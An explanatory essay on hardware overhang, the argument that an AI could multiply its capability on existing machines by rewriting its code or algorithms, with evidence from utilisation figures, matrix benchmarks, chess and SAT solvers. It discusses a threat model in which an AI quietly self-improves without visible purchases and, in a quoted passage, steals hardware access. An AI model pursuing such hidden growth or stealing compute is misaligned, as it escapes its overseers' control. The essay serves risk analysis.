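# Hardware overhang: how much faster AI could run on the same machines, and what reconfigurable chips would add

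## What hardware overhang means, and the argument built on it

Hardware overhang is the gap between what existing computers achieve with today's software and what they could achieve with better software. For example, a computer might have room for only one copy of an AI program. If someone rewrites the program to do the same work at the same speed using a hundredth of the machine, the computer can run a hundred copies without any new chips. Its overhang before the rewrite was therefore at least a factor of 100.

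People who study catastrophic risk are interested in this because an AI that is good at programming might find the rewrite itself, and its hundred copies might then look for the next one. Such growth needs no purchase or factory that an outsider could see, so a government or a rival company might learn of it only from its effects.

Researchers count such gains in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a hundred copies are a gain of two orders of magnitude and a thousand copies are a gain of three. They measure a computer's work in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Every chip has a peak rate, and real programs usually fall well short of it. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a program turns into useful work.

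Some invented figures show how the factor of 100 could arise. Suppose a computer has a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s and an AI program reaches 10% of it. A programmer rearranges the code so that the arithmetic units spend less time idle, and utilisation rises to 50%. The same computation now runs five times as fast, which is an implementation gain of five. The programmer then finds a method that reaches the same result with a twentieth of the arithmetic. This is an algorithmic gain of 20, so the total gain is 5 × 20 = 100. Researchers often express algorithmic gains through effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the algorithmic gain since some reference date. After both changes, the computer does 500 trillion useful operations a second, and each does the work of 20 under the old method. Its effective compute is therefore 10,000 trillion operations a second, up from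 100 trillion.

Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so raising it from 10% can speed up a program by at most a factor of ten, as long as the chip's peak speed stays the same. The gains from better methods have no such obvious limit.

The chip also limits what a rewrite can change. Most AI runs on GPUs, programmable chips with many arithmetic units that work in parallel. New software changes what a GPU's circuit does, but not the circuit itself. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) has a circuit designed for one purpose and permanently fixed at manufacture. The owner of an FPGA (field-programmable gate array) can change its circuit by loading a new configuration, which sets the chip's logic and wiring, even years after the chip left the factory.

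Hardware overhang concerns only the chips, memory and links already installed. An AI can get more out of them by running the same computation faster, by finding a method that needs less computation or, on a reconfigurable chip, by changing the circuit. Renting or breaking into a second data centre might make the AI just as powerful, but that adds hardware, so it isn't part of the overhang on the first machine. Many writers combine gains from existing hardware with gains from added hardware, which makes their estimates hard to compare.

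### Three uses of one phrase

*Hardware overhang* (2018), an entry by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, uses the term for a situation in which the world already has enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone writes the software for them. Owners could turn those machines over to AI, so there would probably be many such systems soon after the first. The entry also describes the opposite case, in which the software comes while suitable hardware is still expensive. The first powerful AI then costs a great deal to run, and such systems stay rare for a time.

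The number of spare computers and the gap between present and possible software are separate quantities, and either can be large while the other is small. A company that keeps all 10,000 of its GPUs busy with AI day and night has no spare computers. But if a better program could do the same work on 100 of those GPUs, the company has a hundredfold overhang in its software. An argument about self-improvement on fixed hardware requires this second meaning of overhang.

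Which objections count depends on whether the machines are idle or badly used. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay from December 2018, disputes the idea that a promising AI could suddenly expand onto far more hardware. It argues that the AI's developers would already be using nearly as much hardware as they could plausibly get, because otherwise they would be forgoing profit for years. This objection is strong against idle machines but much weaker against badly used ones, since a laboratory can rent every chip it can afford and still run wasteful code on all of them.

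In debates over pausing AI development, people also use "hardware overhang" for the chips that would accumulate during a pause and that developers could put to work all at once when it ended. The discussion forum LessWrong lists posts on the subject under the name *Computing Overhang*. One post's title proposes to "taboo" the term, which in the forum's jargon means to make one's point without using it.

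### How the idea developed

The fixed-hardware version of the argument predates most of the literature on the phrase "hardware overhang". In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) described a self-improving AI through three quantities: power, meaning computing power; efficiency, meaning how much intelligence the AI gets from a given amount of power; and intelligence. In the short term power is constant, or at least capped, but a more intelligent AI can better optimise its own code, and more efficient code makes it more intelligent. This process sustains itself if each gain in intelligence improves efficiency enough to produce another gain at least as large, and stalls if the gains shrink quickly towards nothing.

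Yudkowsky then gave rough estimates of the slack. A first, clumsy AI might need a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. Once it learned to program itself as efficiently as the brain wires itself, it would need only 1% of the machine to match its old intelligence, leaving 99% free. This is almost exactly the case of the hundred copies. He also considered the reverse, in which human programmers turn out to be very good and the first human-equivalent AI might fit into a tenth of a brain's worth of computing power. It would then have no slack to use and might be no better at optimising than the people who made it, so it could stay at human level for years (he guessed ten at most). Yudkowsky describes the essay as a series of educated guesses, and none of these figures is based on measurement. But his argument implies that the worse the first program is, the more its successor can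 gain without new hardware, a point later writers tend to overlook.

Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Anders Sandberg presented *Implications of a software-limited singularity* at a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich in October 2010. *Implications* starts from a forecast by several AI researchers that cheap processing power would exceed that of the human brain within a few decades, that the software for human-level AI would follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics usually attack the step from hardware to software, arguing that having a fast machine does not mean knowing how to program it. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) asked how fast events would unfold if the critics were right.

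Sandberg (2010) gave the gist of their answer in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post from the day after the talk. If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level AI will appear on about the biggest machine any project can afford. Little computing power will be left over for more copies, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If software is what holds AI back, chips will keep improving for years while researchers look for the right insight, and when they find it the available machines will be far better than the AI needs. It can then immediately run in many copies, or faster, or in a bigger version. So an early take-off (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it) should be gradual, and a late one sharp. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a take-off that is both late and smooth.

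He considered the late, sharp kind dangerous. After long disappointment, few people would expect a breakthrough, and the first group to make one would have strong reasons to hurry and compromise on safety. He saw no easy remedy, since few would maintain elaborate protections against something that seemed unlikely, and he doubted that anyone would want to slow down Moore's law.

The reasoning holds for a stock of computers but applies less well to the software gap, because a wasteful program can use all the capacity of the largest machine anyone can afford. An early AI could be short of hardware in Sandberg's sense and still be able to make itself run 100 to 1,000 times faster by rewriting its own code. If gaps of that size are common, an early take-off offers less protection than the title of his post suggests.

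Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's survey chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" followed in 2012, and LessWrong gives it as a reference for "computing overhang". Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) restated the question of the loop with an analogy from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, each neutron leads on average to *k* further neutrons, so the reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. Yudkowsky let *k* stand for the return on intelligence that an AI puts back into improving intelligence, and laid out three outcomes. With *k* below one, the effort fizzles. With *k* slightly above one, AI adds to growth at the gradual pace of a whole economy. With *k* well above one, there is an explosion, in which the AI improves itself quickly "by rewriting its own software or by buying (or stealing) access" to much more hardware,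 with no need to build chip factories first. The quotation merges two routes. An AI that rewrites its software is drawing on the overhang of its own machine, while one that buys or steals access to other computers leaves evidence such as invoices or signs of a break-in.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the speed of take-off a standard topic. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide from October of that year, summarises the chapter. Bostrom's model is a single equation:

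rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. A slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate take-off was likely. He expected effort to rise as AI attracted money and then began to supply the effort itself, and he thought recalcitrance would probably fall. One reason he expected low recalcitrance was that a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. He found the recalcitrance of algorithms hard to judge, but thought it might be very low if everything were ready except one last insight. In this model, an overhang of either kind would be a period of low recalcitrance that ended when the AI had used up the overhang.

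Recent work by Forethought, a research organisation, focuses on software. It uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for AI progress that accelerates as AI improves AI software while the hardware stays the same. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists neural network architecture, training methods, data and scaffolding (the ordinary programs that surround an AI model and help it carry out tasks) among the possible sources of improvement. Forethought argues that soon after AI systems can do AI research by themselves, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers. Manufacturing would not limit their progress, which could outpace society's ability to prepare.

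### The premises

The argument that has come out of this history has five steps and an optional sixth.

1. AI programs use their machines far below the best possible use.
2. Changes to software can close much of the gap.
3. An AI skilled at programming and research can find those changes.
4. The gains multiply, and they turn into greater capability.
5. The gains arrive quickly, before people outside the project can respond.
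6. (Optional.) An AI that can also rewire its circuits gains more still.

If the first five hold, an AI could grow more powerful by several orders of magnitude in a short time on the hardware it already has. Each is a matter of degree, so if one holds only in part, the predicted gain is smaller but doesn't disappear. For example, if programs use the hardware a thousand times less efficiently than they could, and better software can recover only a tenth of that factor, an AI could still gain a factor of a hundred.

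Machines may fall short of their best use for reasons that software cannot fix, as when arithmetic units wait for data that the memory cannot deliver any faster. Evidence that software can recover a lot comes mostly from old programs. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Why AI may not foom* compares two ways of speeding up a decades-old Fortran program. Recompiling it, or translating the same code again for a modern machine, might make it eight times as fast, though the commenter would have guessed two to four. Replacing it with a modern program for the same problem is more likely to make the work a thousand times as fast. The thousandfold figure comes from a graph in a 2004 report on large-scale simulation across the sciences. The graph covers only simulations of magnetohydrodynamics, the study of fluids that conduct electricity, but the commenter considers it typical of much of computational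 mathematics. It shows that a program can be a thousand times slower than necessary without its first users knowing. It is not evidence that today's AI programs are that slow, since very able engineers have worked on them from the start.

The main difficulty for the claim that an AI would find large gains is that those engineers may already have found them. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one participant doubts that easy sources of improvement would remain when human-level AI arrives, because developers will already have exploited any that don't require human-level intelligence. Another replies that the ability to use such resources might jump suddenly, but concedes that the jump would then need explaining. A less dramatic answer is that engineers optimise a program only as far as the saving repays their time, so when programming labour becomes cheap and plentiful, work that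 was never worth a salary becomes worth doing. Nobody can say from first principles how much such work there is. The argument holds only if it yields gains of orders of magnitude, rather than a steady trickle of small savings.

Separate gains can be multiplied together as long as they do not overlap, but it is less certain how much capability the extra computation would add. A hundredfold gain could run a hundred copies of a program, but the copies would have to coordinate their work. Sandberg observed that 10,000 people researching for one year likely cannot beat 1,000 people working on the same thing for ten. Using the gain to run a larger or faster AI avoids this problem, but on many problems in computer science each further step in performance takes several times as much computation as the last. If the factor is ten, a hundredfold gain gives two steps and a thousandfold gain gives three.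 Yudkowsky set out this case for a fizzle in 2013 and answered it with evidence from human evolution. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so he argued that the gap between the two species cannot have required an exponential increase in hardware and came mostly from better algorithms. He admitted that the comparison provides almost no numerical estimates, and that some of the gap comes from language and from the large number of humans.

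A feedback loop can exist and still be slow. The guide to Bostrom's chapter uses Google as an example. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast, and it would take a very long series of such steps for anyone to notice an acceleration. The feedback would be stronger for an AI that did most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom calls the point at which an AI starts to do this the crossover, and the argument from hardware overhang assumes that an AI can reach it while a large part of the gap is still open. Even after the crossover, the gains may run out. Suppose the first round of rewriting yields one order of magnitude and each later round yields half as many orders as the round before. The total then approaches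 but never exceeds two orders of magnitude, a factor of 100, however fast the rounds follow one another.

The premise about rewiring is optional because the earlier premises can all hold on chips with fixed circuits. Most AI runs on GPUs, whose wiring no program can alter. The premise matters only for an AI that runs on FPGAs or can access them, and that AI would have to be good at designing circuits as well as writing code.

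## Running the same computation faster

The argument's first premise is that AI programs run far slower than their machines allow. Rewriting an ordinary program for speed, without changing the machine or the amount of arithmetic, shows how large such a gap can be. Leiserson (2018) did this in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, an MIT lecture, with a program that multiplies two square matrices (grids of numbers). Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in today's AI models.

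Each matrix had 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so the job took about 137 billion arithmetic operations. The machine was a rented Amazon server with two Intel processors of nine cores each and a peak of 836 billion FLOP/s. The first version of the program was a few lines of Python, which is easy to write but slow to run.

| Version | Time (seconds) | Factor at this step | Total factor | Share of peak |
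|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 21,042 | | 1 | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 | 118 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3 | 385 | 0.3% |
| All 18 cores in use | 3.04 | 18 | 6,921 | 5.4% |
| Work divided into tiles | 1.79 | 1.7 | 11,772 | 9.2% |
| Tiles within tiles | 1.30 | 1.4 | 16,197 | 12.6% |
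| Vector instructions from the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 | 41.7% |

Python is slow mainly because an interpreter reads and decodes each statement while the program runs. A compiler translates a whole C program into the processor's own instructions before it runs. The next improvement came from swapping the order of the loops. The computer stores a matrix row by row and fetches memory in blocks of eight neighbouring numbers. The original program read down the columns of one matrix, so it used only one number from each block before jumping 4,096 places to the next number. The reordered program read along the rows and used all eight.

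Tiling also reduces memory accesses. Calculating one full row of 4,096 results took about 16.8 million accesses, because the program had to read the whole second matrix. Calculating the same number of results as a 64-by-64 tile takes only about 528,000. Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once. The compiler can insert them automatically, but Leiserson nearly doubled the speed again by writing them by hand and rearranging the data.

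*There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020), published in *Science*, gives the example with somewhat different timings. According to Mytton's *Paper notes*, its C version was 47 times as fast as the Python version, and its fully tuned version was 62,806 times as fast.

Either total is close to five orders of magnitude, but few programs can be sped up that much. Matrix multiplication is unusually regular and easy to split among cores, and Leiserson told his students that they would not generally see speedups this large. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* describes the future gains from better software, algorithms and hardware design as "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", and subject to diminishing returns.

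### How much utilisation leaves to gain

The last column of the table gives utilisation, which limits any further speed-up. If the number of operations stays the same, a program at utilisation *U* can become at most 1/*U* times as fast. The Python program used about one part in 128,000 of the server's peak, so no such rewrite could have made it more than about 128,000 times as fast. Leiserson made it 53,292 times as fast, which left a further factor of 2.4 at most.

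The same sum works for training, the process that sets a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) by running it on huge amounts of text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, produce the model's output, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameter. There is also a smaller term for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. Utilisation is then

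tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak operations per second.

Suppose a chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s trains a model of 10 billion parameters at 5,000 tokens a second. It performs 300 trillion useful operations a second, which is 30% of its peak, so the same training could run at most 3.3 times faster on that chip. If the chip were already at 40% of its peak, the training could run at most 2.5 times faster.

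Published utilisation figures for recent training runs vary widely. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives 40% to 70% for frontier models, the most capable of their time, which would limit any speedup to a factor of between 1.4 and 2.5. But that range comes from earlier publications, and the leading AI companies seem not to publish current figures. Some developers who measured their own runs report much lower utilisation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady running in pretraining, the main stage of training, on NVIDIA's B300 chips. The average falls to 18% when it includes the slow periods after restarts. The corresponding limits on speedup are factors of 4.8 and 5.6. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a project well below frontier scale, also reports an average of about 21% in pretraining, with 31% in the best stretches. Utilisation was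 about 8% in a middle stage of training, which raises the limit to a factor of 12.5, and well below 10% in post-training, when developers refine the model's behaviour.

Some of the variation comes from differences in what is counted. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 chips whose reported utilisation rose from 26% to 33%, apparently because the new figure included this repeated work. The run was no faster. The lower figure is the right one for estimating the limit on future gains, because a program that avoided the repetition would save that time too.

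No programmer can expect to recover the whole gap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* estimates that exchanging data between chips reduces performance by 10–15% on 64 GPUs. If the GPUs pass work along like an assembly line, they also sit idle while the line fills and empties, which reduces performance by another 15–25% with four stages. Some losses are easier to fix. On a cluster of 512 GPUs, scattering a job across distant machines can make it two to three times slower, but programmers can avoid this by requesting machines that are next to each other. The guide's rule of thumb is to aim for more than 40% of peak speed. Going from 20% to 40% would double a run's speed, well short of the fivefold gain that the formula allows.

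### Why text generation leaves the arithmetic idle

Utilisation can also be low because the chip is waiting for data from memory. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that a GPU may then look busy on ordinary monitoring tools even as its useful work falls to a smaller share of its peak. Programmers call such work memory-bound, and the most important example is a model writing an answer. In training, the model can process many tokens together because the text already exists, but when it writes, it must finish each token before starting the next, and the chip must read all the parameters from memory for every token.

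Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, and runs on a chip that reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second and performs 2,000 trillion operations a second. Generating each token requires reading all 70 billion bytes, which takes about 0.021 seconds, so a single user gets at most 48 tokens a second. Each token also takes about two operations per parameter, by the formula in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), or 140 billion here. The chip could do that about 14,000 times a second, so its utilisation at 48 tokens a second is about 0.3%. The 1/*U* formula allows a 300-fold speedup, but more efficient code can't provide any of it for this user, because the program is already reading as fast as the memory can deliver.

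Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use a formula known as the roofline model to cover both limits:

highest possible speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read from memory in a second. In the example, the bandwidth is 3.35 trillion bytes a second and the program performs two operations on each byte, so it can perform at most 6.7 trillion operations a second. To keep all the arithmetic units busy, the program would need to perform about 600 operations on each byte.

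Companies that serve AI models get closer to this by batching, or working on many users' answers together. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for the next token of every user in the batch. With 300 users, it performs 600 operations per byte and can in principle produce all 14,000 tokens a second, 48 for each user.

In practice the chip falls far short of that, because each time it adds a token to a user's text it must also read a cache of intermediate results for that text. Patel and Singh calculate that this cache is 1.3 billion bytes for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a text of about 4,000 tokens. With 32 such users, the chip reads about 42 billion bytes of cache as well as the 70 billion bytes of parameters. It then produces about 960 tokens a second in total, 20 times as many as for one user, but each user's speed drops from 48 tokens a second to 30. With 300 users,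 the caches would be more than five times the size of the parameters. Even if the chip had room for them, it would produce only about 2,200 tokens a second in total.

Batching does not speed up a single chain of reasoning. If a problem takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, one copy of the model needs about 35 minutes at 48 tokens a second. Other copies on the same chip cannot shorten that, because each step depends on the one before. An AI on fixed hardware can use batching to run more copies of itself, but the copies have to divide the work, with the losses that Sandberg described for large teams of researchers.

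An owner can speed up a single copy in several ways. With eight chips, each can hold and read an eighth of the parameters, which makes the copy up to eight times as fast, though the time the chips spend communicating reduces the gain. But this takes up chips that could have run other copies. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass over its parameters. This helps as long as the guesses are usually right. The owner can also store the parameters in fewer bytes.

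### Lower numerical precision

If each parameter takes four bits instead of eight, the example model shrinks to 35 billion bytes and its top speed for one user doubles to about 96 tokens a second. Many chips also perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so lower precision can speed up training too. The 1/*U* limit therefore holds only for a given number format. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures training with four-bit numbers against the chip's peak for 16-bit numbers, so utilisation can exceed 100%.

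Storing parameters in four bits reduces accuracy, because each one has to be rounded to one of only 16 possible values, but the loss is surprisingly small. Patel and Singh describe a method called GPTQ that compensates for the rounding errors. It stores parameters in three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy, and it can convert a model of 175 billion parameters in a few GPU-hours.

Rounding the intermediate results that pass through the model is harder. In models above roughly 6.7 billion parameters, a few of these results are often about 100 times as large as the rest. If the 256 values that eight bits provide have to cover −100 to 100, they are about 0.8 apart, so any ordinary result between −1 and 1 is rounded to −0.8, 0 or 0.8. Accuracy then drops sharply. One remedy is to keep the few large results in a more precise format and round only the others, which gives up a little of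 the saving.

Lowering precision can't make computation many orders of magnitude faster. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of 16 cuts the data the chip must read by a factor of four, and going down to one bit would cut it by only another factor of four. The arithmetic speeds up only if the installed chip has circuits for the shorter format. Patel and Singh call lower precision the most widely deployed of the software techniques they review, so an AI's developers may already store its parameters in eight or four bits.

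### Have engineers already taken the easy gains?

The main objection to expecting large gains was that human engineers, who have good reason to look for them, may already have found them. If a training run costs $100 million, making it 10% faster saves about $9 million, enough to pay a large team.

The matrix example supports the objection. Intel's library of ready-made mathematical routines for its processors multiplied the matrices in 0.41 seconds on Leiserson's server, almost the same time as his own best version. *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023) found that only the first call to the library was that slow and that later calls took about 0.30 seconds. Even a beginner can use routines of this kind. In a quick test in *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, one line of Python that called the standard NumPy library multiplied two matrices over 3,000 times as fast as plain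 Python loops. AI programs already use such libraries for nearly all of their heavy arithmetic, so an AI could not make them 53,292 times faster in the same way.

The objection is weaker for new research code, which is seldom worth weeks of tuning and may need an operation that no library yet contains. Such code can be extremely slow even when it is very simple. Computer Enhance's *Python Revisited* speeds up a loop that only adds numbers by a factor of more than 8,000. *True Stories* also describes a company's recommendation program that took about a second to respond until its author rewrote it in C, after which it took less than a hundredth of a second. The writer Gwern has collected links to show that order-of-magnitude speed-ups are common in software, although a collection of successes doesn't show how often programmers looked for a speed-up and found none.

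Research code for AI is rarely as slow as this, because even a rough experiment usually calls fast libraries for its matrix multiplications. The less tuned stages of *EngGPT2* may be a better guide, and they could have run at most about 12 times as fast. The developers accepted 8% utilisation in the middle stage for the sake of better training, so not all of the shortfall was waste. That stage took roughly 12,000 GPU-hours, whereas pretraining ran for 23 days on up to 512 GPUs, or as much as 280,000 GPU-hours. If pretraining did take that long, making the middle stage ten times as fast would have saved only about 4% of the computing time for the two stages together.

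Code that uses one chip well can also use a newer chip poorly. Schardl ran the tiles-within-tiles version from Leiserson's table on a newer server with 5.5 times the peak speed. The program ran only about 20% faster, and its share of the peak fell from 12.6% to 2.7%. New hand-written vector code raised the share to 57.7%, making the program 21 times faster on the same machine. An AI that optimised code for a new chip before human engineers did could achieve a similar gain. But Intel's own library already reached 49.2% on the newer server, so for a standard operation like this one, the chip's maker already provided most of the speedup. New AI chips now come out about once a year, which may partly explain why the *Beam Model Technical Report* shows such low utilisation on a recent one.

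For the heavily tuned code that trains and serves the largest models, the objection mostly holds. The companies already batch their users and store parameters in short formats, and their engineers have spent years improving the routines that use the most computing time. The remaining gains are hard to find by reasoning alone. Schardl tried a version of the matrix program that read from the fastest cache half as often, but it ran about 20% slower because it had to rearrange numbers more and the processor had too few units for that. Finding gains therefore takes many trials, which suits an AI, and AI systems have already found some. But the total possible gain is small. At a utilisation of 40%, perfect code would be 2.5 times as fast, and even at the 18% in the *Beam Model Technical Report* it would be less than six times as fast.

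An AI able to do this work would probably already run on heavily tuned code, since its developers would pay for every hour of its computing time. To run 1,000 times faster on the same chips, it would have to find methods that need far fewer operations.

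## Needing less computation: better algorithms on old machines

Running a modern program on an old computer is one way to measure how much better algorithms help. Chess suits this test because programmers have worked on it since the 1950s and rate their programs on a single scale, called Elo. The gap between two ratings predicts the score of a match, so a player rated 100 Elo above an opponent should win about 64% of the points, and one rated 400 Elo above should win about 91%.

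In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips designed only for chess. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong user hippke asked how small a computer could have beaten him with later software.

The test program was Stockfish 8, one of the strongest programs that search through positions without a neural network. To imitate older computers, hippke limited the number of positions the program could examine and simulated 10,000 games against slower copies of Stockfish and older programs. Using published benchmarks, hippke converted each limit into a processor speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and each speed into an approximate year.

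Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 at about 100,000 MIPS, the speed of a PC in 2019. At 68 MIPS its rating was 2,850, Kasparov's level. The 100 MHz version of Intel's 486 chip, which went on sale in 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS. A desktop computer could therefore have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did, if anyone had known how to program it. The post is less clear about the speeds in between. It puts a rating of 3,000 at a few thousand MIPS, but it also describes the drop in speed to that point as two to three orders of magnitude, which would mean a few hundred.

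To estimate the overhang, hippke compared the computing speed that each period's programs needed to reach a given rating with the speed that Stockfish 8 needed. At its widest, the gap was slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude. Doubling every 18 months for ten years gives a factor of about 100, which is closer to the lower end of that range. The gap was narrower on the even older 386 computers, because no method can do much on a very slow machine.

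### What the chess result leaves out

The simulated machines all had the same amount of memory, although a typical PC of 1994 had much less than a modern one. This probably matters little for Stockfish, whose rating changes by only a few points with memory size, but more for neural networks. The neural chess program Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000, and its larger networks may not run on old machines. If future AI programs need memory or circuits that older chips lack, better software will not make those chips useful.

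The experiment also sets no upper limit on the gap, because it compares old programs with one from 2016, not with the best possible program. By August 2020, Stockfish 11 was already about 150 points stronger than Stockfish 8 at modern speeds. hippke guessed that the total gain on old machines would stay below three orders of magnitude, but the experiment doesn't test this. The post's forecast that future algorithms will get two to three orders of magnitude more out of today's hardware extrapolates from chess alone.

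Another difficulty is that developers use modern computers to create modern chess programs. They run huge numbers of test games and use the results to improve the program. The 486 could have run Stockfish 8, but a programmer who had only a 486 might never have produced it. An AI on fixed hardware has to find the better program on the same machine that will run it.

### Why two tests give two answers

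In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes of up to $10,000 for a two-match experiment to separate better software from software that merely suits bigger computers. In one match, a new program plays an old program on the old program's hardware, and the new program's computation is reduced until the two are equal. In the other, they play on the new program's hardware, and the old program's computation is increased until it catches up. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new program might need only 1% of the old hardware, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new hardware.

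The answers differ because extra speed adds less strength as a program gets faster. In the discussion under the post, hippke estimated that a doubling of computation adds about 300 points at very low speeds, but only about 30 after some ten doublings. Suppose a new program is 300 points stronger than an old one at every speed. On a very slow machine, the old program could catch up with about twice the computation. On a fast machine, it would need at least ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the computation.

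The match on old hardware is more relevant to overhang, because the program improves while the machine stays the same. It also tends to give the smaller estimate. Christiano wanted the new program to use no more memory than the old machine had. He also wanted to exclude stored endgames and other knowledge produced on large computers if the old program's makers could not have done the computation needed to produce them.

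The follow-up, hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), reports the other match. Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, played 1,000 games against a current Stockfish on a modern computer and lost all of them. The match gave no ratio, because a program that loses every game could be slightly too weak to draw or far too weak. Based on the two programs' published ratings, Rebel would be expected to draw about one game in 2,200.

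A comparison of two versions of Stockfish worked better. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021, so better software alone halved the computation needed every 19 months. Good desktop processors became about eight times as fast over the same period. That extra speed closed 30% to 50% of the rating gap between the versions, which leaves 50% to 70% for software. The games were very short, 30 seconds or less, and hippke only assumed that longer games would give the same result.

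Some of that factor of 32 may also depend on computation not counted in the test. Stockfish has used a small neural network to judge positions since version 12, and training that network took computation. A commenter under Christiano's post gives a more extreme example from the board game Go. The program KataGo reaches a high amateur rank on a single processor core with almost no search, while older programs cannot reach that rank even on large clusters. KataGo's skill comes from a network trained on far more powerful hardware.

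### Logic problems and other kinds of software

A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for true or false values for its variables that make the whole formula true. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old and new solvers on a PC from 1999 and a server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

| Solver | Year | Problems solved on the 1999 PC | Problems solved on the 2019 server |
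|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

On average, the new solvers solved 94 problems on the old PC, and the old solvers solved 80 on the new server. Counting every problem solved by at least one solver in the group, both groups solved 124. Two decades of better algorithms therefore helped about as much as two decades of better hardware. Fichte and colleagues did not express this gain as a speedup factor. The server's clock was about 6.4 times as fast as the PC's, and its processor also did more in each cycle, so the algorithmic gain on these problems was probably somewhat more than tenfold.

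MapleSat19, the newest solver, won the 2019 competition and solved the most problems on the server, but it came last of the three new solvers on the old PC. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its makers had tuned it to modern hardware. The choice of problems also affects the result. Fichte and colleagues deliberately picked problems within reach of the old solvers and the old PC, and harder ones could have widened the gap between old and new methods.

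Progress in other fields has been very uneven. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work, including work on linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints. One commercial solver became more than 1,000 times as fast between 1988 and 1995. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made linear programming only nine times as fast, but they made a harder variant, with whole-number variables, 50 times as fast. The review also covers a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms. For problems with a million items, 30% to 43% of the families improved faster than hardware, while many others hardly improved.

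These cases show that a 100- to 1,000-fold gain on the same machine is possible, but such gains may not be typical, and the largest took many people years to find.

### How quickly AI training has improved

Researchers usually plot the ability of AI models against the computation used to train them. The curve rises because more training makes a model more capable. A better method shifts the curve to the left, so the same ability needs less computation, and the size of the shift is the algorithmic gain.

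Ho and colleagues estimated the shift from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text:

loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that no model could remove, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that methods improve at a steady exponential rate, so that each parameter and token counts for more every year, and found the rates that best fitted the published results. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so the two growth rates add up to one rate for computation. The computation needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of nearly three each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months.

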